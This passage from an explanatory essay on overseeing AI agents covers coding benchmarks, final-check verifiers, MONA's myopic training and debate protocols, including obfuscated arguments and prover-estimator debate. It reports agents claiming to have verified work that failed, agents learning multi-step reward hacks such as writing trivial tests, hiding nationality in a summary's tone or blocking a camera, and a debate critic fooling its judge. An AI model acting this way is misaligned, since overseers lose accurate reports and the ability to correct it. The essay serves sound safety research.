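| The code breaks formatting or typing rules | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| The code has other problems, such as being brittle or hard to read | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Every change had at least three of these problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developer spent on the whole task.

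Most of these failures are omissions, not interactions. Missing documentation doesn't stop the code from working. The developers' tests covered only the first row of the table, and a longer checklist would have found the rest. Passing the tests was a poor predictor of results in the other four rows, although four changes are too few to be sure. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software projects.

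### What maintainers would merge

METR later repeated the comparison with real maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes were for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

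That figure already allows for how strict the maintainers were. They also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore rescaled the scores so that 68% approval counted as 100%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. One possible reason, "breaks other code", resembles the interactions that planners study, because such a change solves the reported problem but damages another part of the program. Many other rejections were for poor code quality, so the study doesn't show that half of the changes interacted badly with other code. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write code that maintainers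 would accept.

The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models have improved since, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) suggests that AI had begun to speed up experienced developers, after the models of early 2025 had slowed them down. But newer benchmarks that apply maintainers' standards still find many failures. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. Maintainers write a list of conditions for each task, and a change that fails any essential condition scores zero. Some conditions protect the existing code or limit how much the agent may change. Others require the agent's own tests to fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the repair can't show that the repair worked.

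In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). They had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks. Cognition reports that models still struggle with unstated constraints and with the long-term consequences of their changes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested the same two models in November on 100 tasks that also have conditions a change must meet, and they scored 67.3% and 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, none of the seven models tested got full marks in all five attempts. Pigott selected the tasks for difficulty, so agents probably fail less often on ordinary work.

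One of Cognition's examples involves an interaction with code that doesn't exist yet. The task was to send every warning in a program through a new function, LOG_WARNING. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the program's error output. LOG_WARNING currently writes to the error output too, so the user sees the right message. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. No test of what the program does today can find this problem, even if it covers the whole program. The maintainers caught it because they had thought about how the code might change.

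Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other good solutions. METR looked for this in 27 problems and found it in only one.

### Meeting the budget by breaking a tool

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an office. An agent reviews a company's software subscriptions and recommends which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. Cancelling a cheap tool that hardly anyone uses would bring spending within the budget. But another tool that the company wants to keep needs an integration that the cheap one supports.

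This is clobbering by a single step, and a causal link from the cheap tool to the other one would show it. The plan will pass a check of the budget and a check that the company cancelled only tools with few users. To catch the mistake, someone has to record what the other tool depends on, which isn't in the budget or the usage figures.

Ritchie and colleagues also describe how an agent could lose information between subtasks. It might notice that automated accounts do most of the work in a heavily used tool but pass on only the number of human logins, which makes the tool look idle. These examples are illustrations, not measured failures. The researchers trained a model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved programming, and its success rate on a software benchmark rose by 5.8 percentage points. They think the training taught the model to keep track of larger goals during detailed work,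 but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Measuring how often agents complete the parts but fail the whole is harder. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on tasks spread across phones, computers and smart-home devices, such as combining a phone calendar with a spreadsheet and then scheduling a household device. The best agent completed 12.5% of the tasks. About 28.7% of the failed runs met at least one of the conditions for success. The other 71% met none, so correct parts that didn't fit together can't explain most of the failures.

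### Reports that everything was verified

One remedy is to ask the agent to check the whole result before it stops. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works in *Finding the Right Fit*, while comparing software harnesses for AI models. They read all 45 failures of the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness on 63 hard command-line tasks. In 35 of these failures the agent finished with a report, and in all 35 reports it claimed to have verified every requirement.

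The pairing solved the other 18 tasks. If all of those runs ended with the same assurance, about two-thirds of the reports containing it were false. In three of the failures, the agent had noticed something wrong but dismissed it, for instance as a fault in its own testing code. Each time, the benchmark's grader failed the work for the same problem.

In one task, the agent had to design a simple game console whose video output matched a reference image exactly. It didn't have the image, so it built its own model of the console to compare the output with. The agent made some repairs, but a small mismatch remained. It then compared frame 40 of the output with frame 60 of its model, found no difference, and reported that every pixel was right. When the harness prompted it to check all the requirements again, it used the same comparison for seven more turns. The grader found 123 wrong pixels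 out of 61,440. In another harness, the same AI model fixed the fault and passed.

Li and colleagues conclude that more checking can't make up for lacking the right criterion. The agent checked the whole console, but against its own standard. In the pairs of runs they studied closely, the request to check again never decided the outcome. The 35 reports all come from one model in one harness, so other agents may be more or less reliable.

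### A final check and repair

A separate verification stage can compare the finished work with the original request. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, built one into a system for everyday jobs such as preparing reports and presentations. The system works as follows:

1. It splits the request into at most six subtasks and completes them in order, passing on short answers and any files.
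2. It combines the answers and files into a finished product.
3. A verifier compares the product with the original request, the answers to the subtasks and the attached files.
4. If the verifier finds a problem, the system repairs that part instead of starting again, and the verifier checks the new version.

In one example, a user asked for changes to a slide presentation about the language of flowers. The first subtask gathered text and images, but the second failed to edit the slides because of a file error. The verifier detected that the presentation was missing, the system then produced it, and the second check passed. This shows that the verification stage can catch a missing part, which is easier than detecting a conflict between two finished parts.

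To measure how much each stage helped, the researchers tested all four combinations of including or omitting the division and the final check. Each version used the model GLM-5.2 on the same 104 tasks. An AI judge scored the results against the benchmark's criteria.

| Version | Average score (out of 1) | Perfect results | Average time | Share of tasks repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0.771 | 52 | 27.6 minutes | – |
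| Division only | 0.804 | 54 | 38.1 minutes | – |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 51 | 29.7 minutes | 3.9% |
| Both | 0.821 | 58 | 53.6 minutes | 8.6% |

The final check alone appears to help as much as dividing the work, and it adds only about two minutes. However, it led to repairs in only about four tasks. Even if every repair had turned a worthless result into a perfect one, the average score would have risen by less than 0.04. The measured gain was 0.033, so some of it is probably due to chance differences between runs. Adding the final check to the divided version raised the score by only 0.017 and took another 15 minutes per task.

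In the full version, the verifier passed 95 of 104 results at the first attempt and six more after repairs. But the judge gave only 58 results a perfect score, so at least 43 of the 101 results that the verifier passed fell short of the benchmark's criteria. An overseer without those criteria would have seen only that 101 of 104 results passed.

### Who can judge the whole?

Checking the whole result brings back the difficulty that dividing the work was meant to avoid, unless the result is easy to test, like a solved Rubik's Cube.

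The overseer could pay experts, but this rarely makes sense for a single request. The maintainers who wrote the conditions for the first version of FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks, while the tasks in METR's first study took developers 1.3 hours each. That much work makes sense for a benchmark because researchers can use the same conditions to test many models. Experts also disagree, as the maintainers did when they rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

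Experts could instead review a random sample of results. If they examine 30 and find nothing wrong, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten results from the same process are bad. Sampling is useful for routine work, but it doesn't show that any particular result is good, and a large research project may produce only one result. It also requires experts who can judge a result as a whole, and there may be no such experts for the hardest work.

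An AI verifier is much cheaper, but the overseer has to decide whether to trust it. The overseer can most safely rely on it to find problems that a person can confirm, such as a missing presentation. A report that nothing is wrong is harder to confirm, because the overseer would have to know what the verifier failed to consider.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also try to supervise each step during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn high rewards. Outcome supervision bases the reward on the final result, while process supervision rewards the agent for the quality of each step. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed process supervision in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023.

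Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for later rewards as well as its own. An agent can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking step because that step makes a later reward easier to get, even though this method seems to limit the agent to steps that a person approves.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA* (2025). In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward for something its developers don't want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Spera's example has the same structure, with two agents that are each safe alone but unsafe together.

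Their solution is to cut the connection between the steps. If rᵢ is the reward for step i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ is a number, at most 1, that may give later rewards less weight. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximises only

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

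### Easy tests and easy code

In the main experiment, the agent, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a short programming problem. It first wrote ten tests for the problem and then wrote code to solve it. One problem was to decide whether a triangle with given sides is isosceles, meaning that at least two sides are equal.

Another language model scored each test on whether it was valid and gave the right answer. By design, the score did not depend on whether the ten tests covered different cases. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests the code passed, with a penalty for length. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

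Suppose that all ten tests use isosceles triangles. Each test is correct, but a program that always answers "yes" will pass all ten. With varied tests, the agent would have to write a real solution, which might pass only six. If we ignore the penalty for length and give later rewards full weight, the tests earn the following credit:

| Tests | Score for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
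|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| All isosceles | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training rewards the easy tests more because they make the next step easier. MONA gives both sets of tests the same credit, so the agent has no reason to learn the trick, though MONA doesn't detect or punish it.

The results followed this pattern in ten training runs of each method. Agents with ordinary training learned to write simple tests and easy code to match. They earned higher rewards than the MONA agents but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same scores, and agents under both tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

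The researchers could have prevented this particular trick by scoring the variety of the tests. They left that score out to represent a flaw that an overseer hasn't noticed, and MONA worked without anyone having to notice it. But the setting was artificial in other ways too, since it had only two steps and the researchers instructed the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

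MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step. When the agent writes the code, it can look at the ten tests and list the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but no larger. Ought's workers and overseers faced the same limit, but here a step that is too large can hide a deliberate trick as well as a mistake.

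### When the forecast uses results

A second experiment shows why the forecast must not depend on what happens later. The agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

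Under ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. In the data, the correct decision was to approve a Welsh applicant's loan, and the agent described that applicant's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant. The summary passed the check but gave the second step information it was not supposed to have. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

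The researchers then tried a forecast that seems more accurate. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval score. The hidden signals came back, even though the agent was still learning from one step at a time. Summaries that revealed nationality led to the best decisions, so they scored highest. An overseer using MONA therefore has to give up evidence about what works, often the best evidence available.

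### Moves the overseer can't foresee

MONA blocks good strategies in the same way as bad ones. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move, because no human overseer would have predicted its value.

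How much MONA loses depends on the forecasts. Perfect forecasts provably lead to the best possible policy, as measured by the original rewards. If the overseer instead forecasts how well an expert would do after each action, an agent that optimises perfectly will do at least as well as the expert. At each step, the agent chooses the best action on the assumption that the expert will finish the job.

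For Rubik's Cube, a perfect forecast would be the exact number of moves left, which Korf could find only by brute force or from a table of every state. An overseer who counted finished pieces instead would discourage solvers from temporarily moving those pieces out of place, which they need to do to solve the cube.

Developers can also compromise by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simple game where an agent has to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a block fall in. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole for two rewards. An agent that plans one step at a time doesn't learn this. But when the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well at the intended task. A range of planning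 lengths still gave good results without the trick, but an overseer who can't recognise the trick would have trouble finding them.

In January 2025, the researchers advised developers against using MONA on existing systems, because monitoring could still catch most reward hacking and MONA might make the systems less capable. They meant it for much more capable systems, whose plans people might not understand.

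MONA also does little to stop an agent from creating a harmful combination of steps by mistake, although it removes the incentive to set one up deliberately. If the overseer of the subscription review doesn't know about the integration, they will see no value in keeping the cheap tool and will approve its cancellation. The overseer needs to know what the other parts of the task depend on to make the forecast, so the forecast is not a local check. An agent that knows about the integration could explain it before the overseer gives a score. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that allowing such explanations can make single-step hacking more likely, because the agent may learn to give reasons that are persuasive but wrong.

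## Debate over an argument too large to read

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a second AI to attack persuasive but wrong explanations. The two AIs take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true, useful information. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### One path through the argument

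In recursive debate, one AI, the proposer, defends an answer by dividing it into subclaims. The other AI, the critic, picks one subclaim to attack. The proposer then divides that subclaim, and they continue until the disputed subclaim is small enough for a person to judge without reading the rest of the argument.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the proposer says that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, with 15 in the lower half and 11 in the upper half. There are 25, and the mistake is in the upper half, so the critic picks that half. The proposer must now divide its 11 primes between two smaller ranges, and at least one of those counts will be wrong too. After at most seven rounds, the proposer is claiming that a particular number, such as 99, is prime. The judge only has to add a few numbers and check whether that last number is prime. A range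 of a million numbers would take about 20 rounds.

In theory, if both AIs debate perfectly, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, including whether an ordinary planning problem without variables has a solution.

However, the example is convenient in two ways. First, the total is the sum of the counts, so a wrong total always means one of the counts is wrong. Irving and colleagues say debate works perfectly in such cases, but they are unsure about evidence that combines in more complicated ways. Second, the critic knows which half contains the mistake.

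### Exposing a conflict between parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. The proposer writes a large pull request, a set of suggested changes to a program, and the critic reviews it.

1. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The proposer traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
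3. The critic disputes one step, which calls a function from a software library.
4. The proposer cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library.

The judge only has to look up the version number, and doesn't need to understand the pull request.

If the critic is right, the fault comes from an interaction between the new code and the installed library. The code is correct for the documented version of the library, and the installed version may suit every other program that uses it, so separate checks of the code and the production system could both pass. The critic can find the conflict because it sees both, and can prove it by naming one function call and one version number. These form a short witness, like the single move and causal link that refute a bad plan for the three blocks.

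A witness can also involve more than two parts. Ana's three bookings passed every pairwise comparison, but a critic could show the judge all three prices, and the judge would see that they add up to $1,100.

Debate can expose waste as well. In another example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs suggest where to go on holiday. If the judge can compare any two destinations, the first AI can win only by naming the best one, because otherwise the second will name a better one. Either can also point out a hidden problem, such as a passport that won't arrive in time. Similarly, if a plan involves separate trips to the bakery and the dairy, a critic could propose the shorter combined trip.

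The rules of the debate have to allow such attacks. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests from 2020 with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could make several claims that were each correct but misleading in combination. The honest debater had to choose one claim to attack, and none was false. The inspector's reports on the room with the dirty floor would create the same difficulty, because each was true at the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters in every round also attack the claim that the other claims together support the answer.

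### Obfuscated arguments

These examples all assume that the critic can find the fault. Barnes and Christiano discovered that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests show it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges, and says that neither range contains a factor. One of these subclaims must be false. But a critic that could always tell which one could keep halving the range until it found the factor, and nobody knows a practical way to find it. If the critic guesses, the debate will almost certainly end with a number that isn't a factor,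 and the proposer will win.

A judge might become suspicious of this argument, since finding factors is famously hard. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by a general recipe. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. Otherwise, the first claim is false. The debater can split each of these claims again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, only one of which is false, and a critic choosing at random has one chance in 1,024 of picking it.

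The human debates covered physics questions, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The early divisions of such an argument did not show which half contained the mistake, and the only obvious way to find it was to examine every step.

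Honest arguments looked much like obfuscated ones. Some had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and a mistake in any one of many steps could have ruined the conclusion. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says probably contains a mistake and the other says probably doesn't. A spot check finds a correct step every time in an honest argument and almost every time in an obfuscated one.

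Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They were also less sure how much obfuscation helps a dishonest debater in free-form debates, where many other tricks are available. But their result shows that a capable critic who wants to find the mistake may still miss it.

A critic that rates the subclaims of an obfuscated argument separately will miss how they depend on each other. If "A" and "if A, then F" each seem 50% likely, multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are true, but the real chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters rate each subclaim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The critic can then give "A" 50% and "if A, then F" 0%, which records the conflict without identifying the false subclaim.

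### Writing out the whole argument

An obfuscated argument works because the proposer never has to write all of it down. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe a protocol in which the proposer must write out the full argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The critic reads it and names one faulty step, and the person checks only that step and the earlier results it uses. They call the protocol doubly efficient because an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation and the judge needs far less. If people's judgements are consistent, the protocol needs the same number of them however long the argument is.

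The critic no longer has to guess, because it can go through the steps one by one. The proposer also can no longer make the dishonest argument about RSA-2048, since it would have to write a separate step for every possible factor.

The drawback is that the proposer must supply the full argument. For the pull request, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument people can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own computation was short. Human experts have a similar problem. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step.

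People's judgements also vary, and the 2023 paper has a version of the protocol that allows for this. Suppose the task is to review research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the proposer leaves out a study because of a flaw. The proposer must predict what share of people would agree that the flaw is clear, say 75%. If the critic objects, several people judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

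Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long argument. If shifting the probability of every judgement by δ can shift the probability of the final answer by up to Kδ, the number of human judgements required grows in proportion to K². The protocol therefore needs many human judgements for arguments that are sensitive to small errors, and the later protocols have the same difficulty.

### Prover-estimator debate

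In a 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to recursive debate but no longer expect the critic to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then has to find a wrong probability. If neither AI can locate the flaw in an argument, the estimator wins.

In the pull-request example, the estimator can judge from the structure of the code where bugs are likely and give low probabilities to claims about those parts, without identifying a specific bug. The prover then has to provide enough tests to show that the probabilities are too low.

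The full protocol works as follows:

1. The prover answers the original question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The system makes a random draw with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the result matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
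3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The system draws one combination using those probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. It compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability for the claim and rewards or penalises the prover according to whether the prover predicted the direction of the difference.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
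6. At the last level, a person judges the chosen subclaim, and the system compares the estimator's probability with that judgement instead of a random draw.

Let p be the estimator's earlier probability for a claim, and let m be 1 if the draw or the person makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. Let s be 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". With k levels left, the prover earns

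s(m − p) / ρᵏ,

where ρ is a number that the designers choose in advance. The estimator loses the same amount. If ρ is greater than 1, the stakes rise at each level, and the person's judgement at the end counts most.

Suppose a claim is true, but the estimator gives it a probability of only 20%. An honest prover says "too low". If the estimator then gives high probabilities to the subclaims, the draw will probably make the claim true, and the prover will earn a reward for exposing the inconsistency. If the estimator stays consistent, it must give some true subclaim too low a probability or some false one too high. The prover follows the worst of these errors down to the next level. Eventually the estimator has to contradict either itself or the person.

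Now suppose the claim is false. The prover divides it into 20 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with rejecting the claim, and it gives every subclaim a 95% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses will be true about 95% of the time, so the prover gains nothing on average by calling the estimate too high or too low.

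The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because separate ratings wouldn't be enough. If twenty independent subclaims were each 95% likely, there would be a 36% chance that all of them were true, which would contradict the estimator's rejection of the claim.

### What the protocol guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results for a debate with d levels of division.

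The completeness result guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does, if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its divisions meet a condition called stability.

The soundness result is about dishonest provers. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

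where η can be as small as the designers like if the estimator does more computation. A prover that answers 70% of questions correctly therefore earns at most about 70% of the amount guaranteed to an honest prover with stable arguments. Training a prover to earn more should push it towards correct answers.

The soundness result holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee any particular answer. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each division. Twenty subclaims can be true or false in more than a million combinations, so practical divisions would have to be smaller. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so developers would still have to find one by training.

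### How sensitive an argument may be

Stability, the condition in the completeness result, limits how much small errors about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let M be the rule that combines them into an answer to the main claim. Replace z with random answers z′, each of which is wrong with probability at most ε. The division is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every such z′,

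P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

For example, if ρ is 4 and each answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

The definition limits marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that each answer is wrong on its own. It does not limit how the errors are related, so it covers cases where several answers are wrong because they rely on the same bad data. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

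Suppose 20 subclaims are all true. One argument needs all of them, while another needs only a majority, at least 11. The table gives the probability that each conclusion holds if each subclaim has a small chance of being wrong.

| Chance that each subclaim is true | All 20, independent errors | All 20, worst case | Majority, independent errors | Majority, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 | Almost 1 | 0.98 |
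| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 | Almost 1 | 0.90 |

If errors are independent, lowering each probability from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the chance that all 20 are true from 0.82 to 0.36, but hardly changes the chance that most are true.

The definition uses the worst case. For the argument that needs all 20 subclaims, the worst case is that errors never coincide. Each error then makes the conclusion fail in a separate case, so this happens with probability 20ε and ρ must be at least 20. For the majority, the worst case is that errors always come in groups of ten, the smallest number that can change the result. The average number of errors is at most 20ε, so these groups occur with probability at most 2ε and ρ can be as low as 2.

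If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the positive findings would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is about 4. Narrower majorities are less stable. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that if only 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a single error is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ is 50.

### When a correct argument fails

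An honest prover can lose with an unstable argument. Suppose all 20 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them. The estimator can still predict that exactly one is false and give each a 95% chance of being true. The same probabilities defeated the obfuscated argument, but here each is only five percentage points too low.

The error shrinks further at each level. After three levels of 20-way division, the estimator can reject a true claim while giving every final subclaim a probability of 99.9875%. When the person confirms that the chosen subclaim is true, that judgement barely differs from the estimator's probability. If each division had needed only a majority, the estimator would have had to give at least one final subclaim a probability of 87.5% or less, and its penalty for the same judgement would have been much larger.

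The protocol can't reliably distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated one, so it errs on the side of rejecting both. The soundness result doesn't require stability, so instability may cause the overseer to lose correct answers but doesn't force the overseer to accept wrong ones.

ρ could be large when subtasks interact, because showing that many parts don't conflict usually requires every one of many claims to be true. The three-block plan works only if none of the 19 relevant comparisons between moves and causal links reveals an unresolved threat. An argument that lists all 19 has a ρ of 19. A person can easily check 19 comparisons, but not the millions that a large program might need. But one unresolved threat is enough to show that a plan fails. If 18 comparisons are fine and one reveals a threat, the conclusion changes only if the answer about that threat is wrong,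 so ρ is 1. Debate is therefore much better suited to showing that a conflict exists than to showing that there are none.

The prover needs only one stable argument, even if most are unstable. For software, it might offer many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single one. Mathematical proofs are harder to make stable, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling precise arguments with Lean, a program that checks proofs, and reserving debate for evidence that requires human judgement.

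Stability also doesn't help if the rule M is wrong. The guarantees assume that correct answers to the subclaims produce a correct answer to the claim. Suppose a prover says that a room is finished if the worker has swept the floor, painted the wall and hung the shelf. All three subclaims can be true even though the floor is dirty. An honest estimator would give each a high probability, and a person judging any of them would agree with the prover. The division needs another subclaim, such as "nothing dirtied the floor after the worker swept it". Li and colleagues require the rule to reject any division that people can't easily verify, but for a large program or research project, verifying the division may be the hard part.

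### A limit on this kind of debate

Li and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the July paper, published a simpler protocol in October 2026. The proposer divides the claim and says which subclaims are true. The critic can then win immediately by showing that the division is too sensitive. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters to the conclusion.

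Suppose the proposer says that two-thirds of papers support a claim, when most do not. The proposer must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. If the critic picks a paper at random from those reported as supporting the claim, it has at least a one in four chance of finding a false report, even without knowing in advance which reports are false.

With d levels, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and the two AIs can repeat the debate until the chance of missing it is small. This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the earlier one. Honesty is also the best strategy for each AI, whatever the other does.

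Li and colleagues also show that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. If every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8ρᵈ judgements, including any the critic makes by predicting what a person would say. For three levels of 20-way conjunctions, that is 6,400 of a possible 8,000 judgements, so the critic saves little compared with reading everything. With majorities of 20 true subclaims instead, the minimum is only seven.

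The limit assumes that the final subclaims are all different and that the critic can learn about human judgement only by asking for or predicting particular verdicts. A protocol that used more knowledge of how people reach judgements might do better, but Li and colleagues doubt that the best-known methods for this would work with people.

### Early experiments

Simpler kinds of debate have had some success in experiments. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested strong AI debaters with weaker AI judges on code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped more than having a single AI argue its case, but only when the judge was capable enough.

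In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a third judged them. Trained without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell. With a critic, its accuracy rose higher and stayed there. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy without one and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers.

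But the critic learned to fool the judge too. It wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary runs this made accuracy collapse, so the researchers limited how much of the critic's writing the judge could see. They recognise that this might also hide substantive criticism, which could be a particular problem for a conflict that takes several steps to explain.

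Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to answer questions about long passages, with stronger models judging the final subclaims. Training did not reliably make the estimators' probabilities more accurate. With the smallest model, the estimator was right only about 60% of the time, and training hardly changed the prover. In one debate they print from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50%.

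Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training, not just the models' size. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations well. The models were tiny by late-2026 standards, the judgements were noisy, and the largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds. They also trained the estimator to be accurate on each subclaim rather than to win the game. Their debates had only a few levels and did not include deliberately obfuscated arguments, so they did not test the problem that the protocol was designed to solve.

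## A safety assessment built from many studies

A debate ends with a person judging one small subclaim. But judging whether a new AI model is safe to release may require hundreds of studies, none of them conclusive, and somebody has to work out what they show together. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this step could go badly wrong even if every study is sound.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research on making AI systems safe. Each generation of agents studies the next, and people and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that the agents sabotage the research.

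The studies can't measure scheming directly, because nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or probes of the model's internal activity. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but here a developer might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

### Wrong studies and wrong totals

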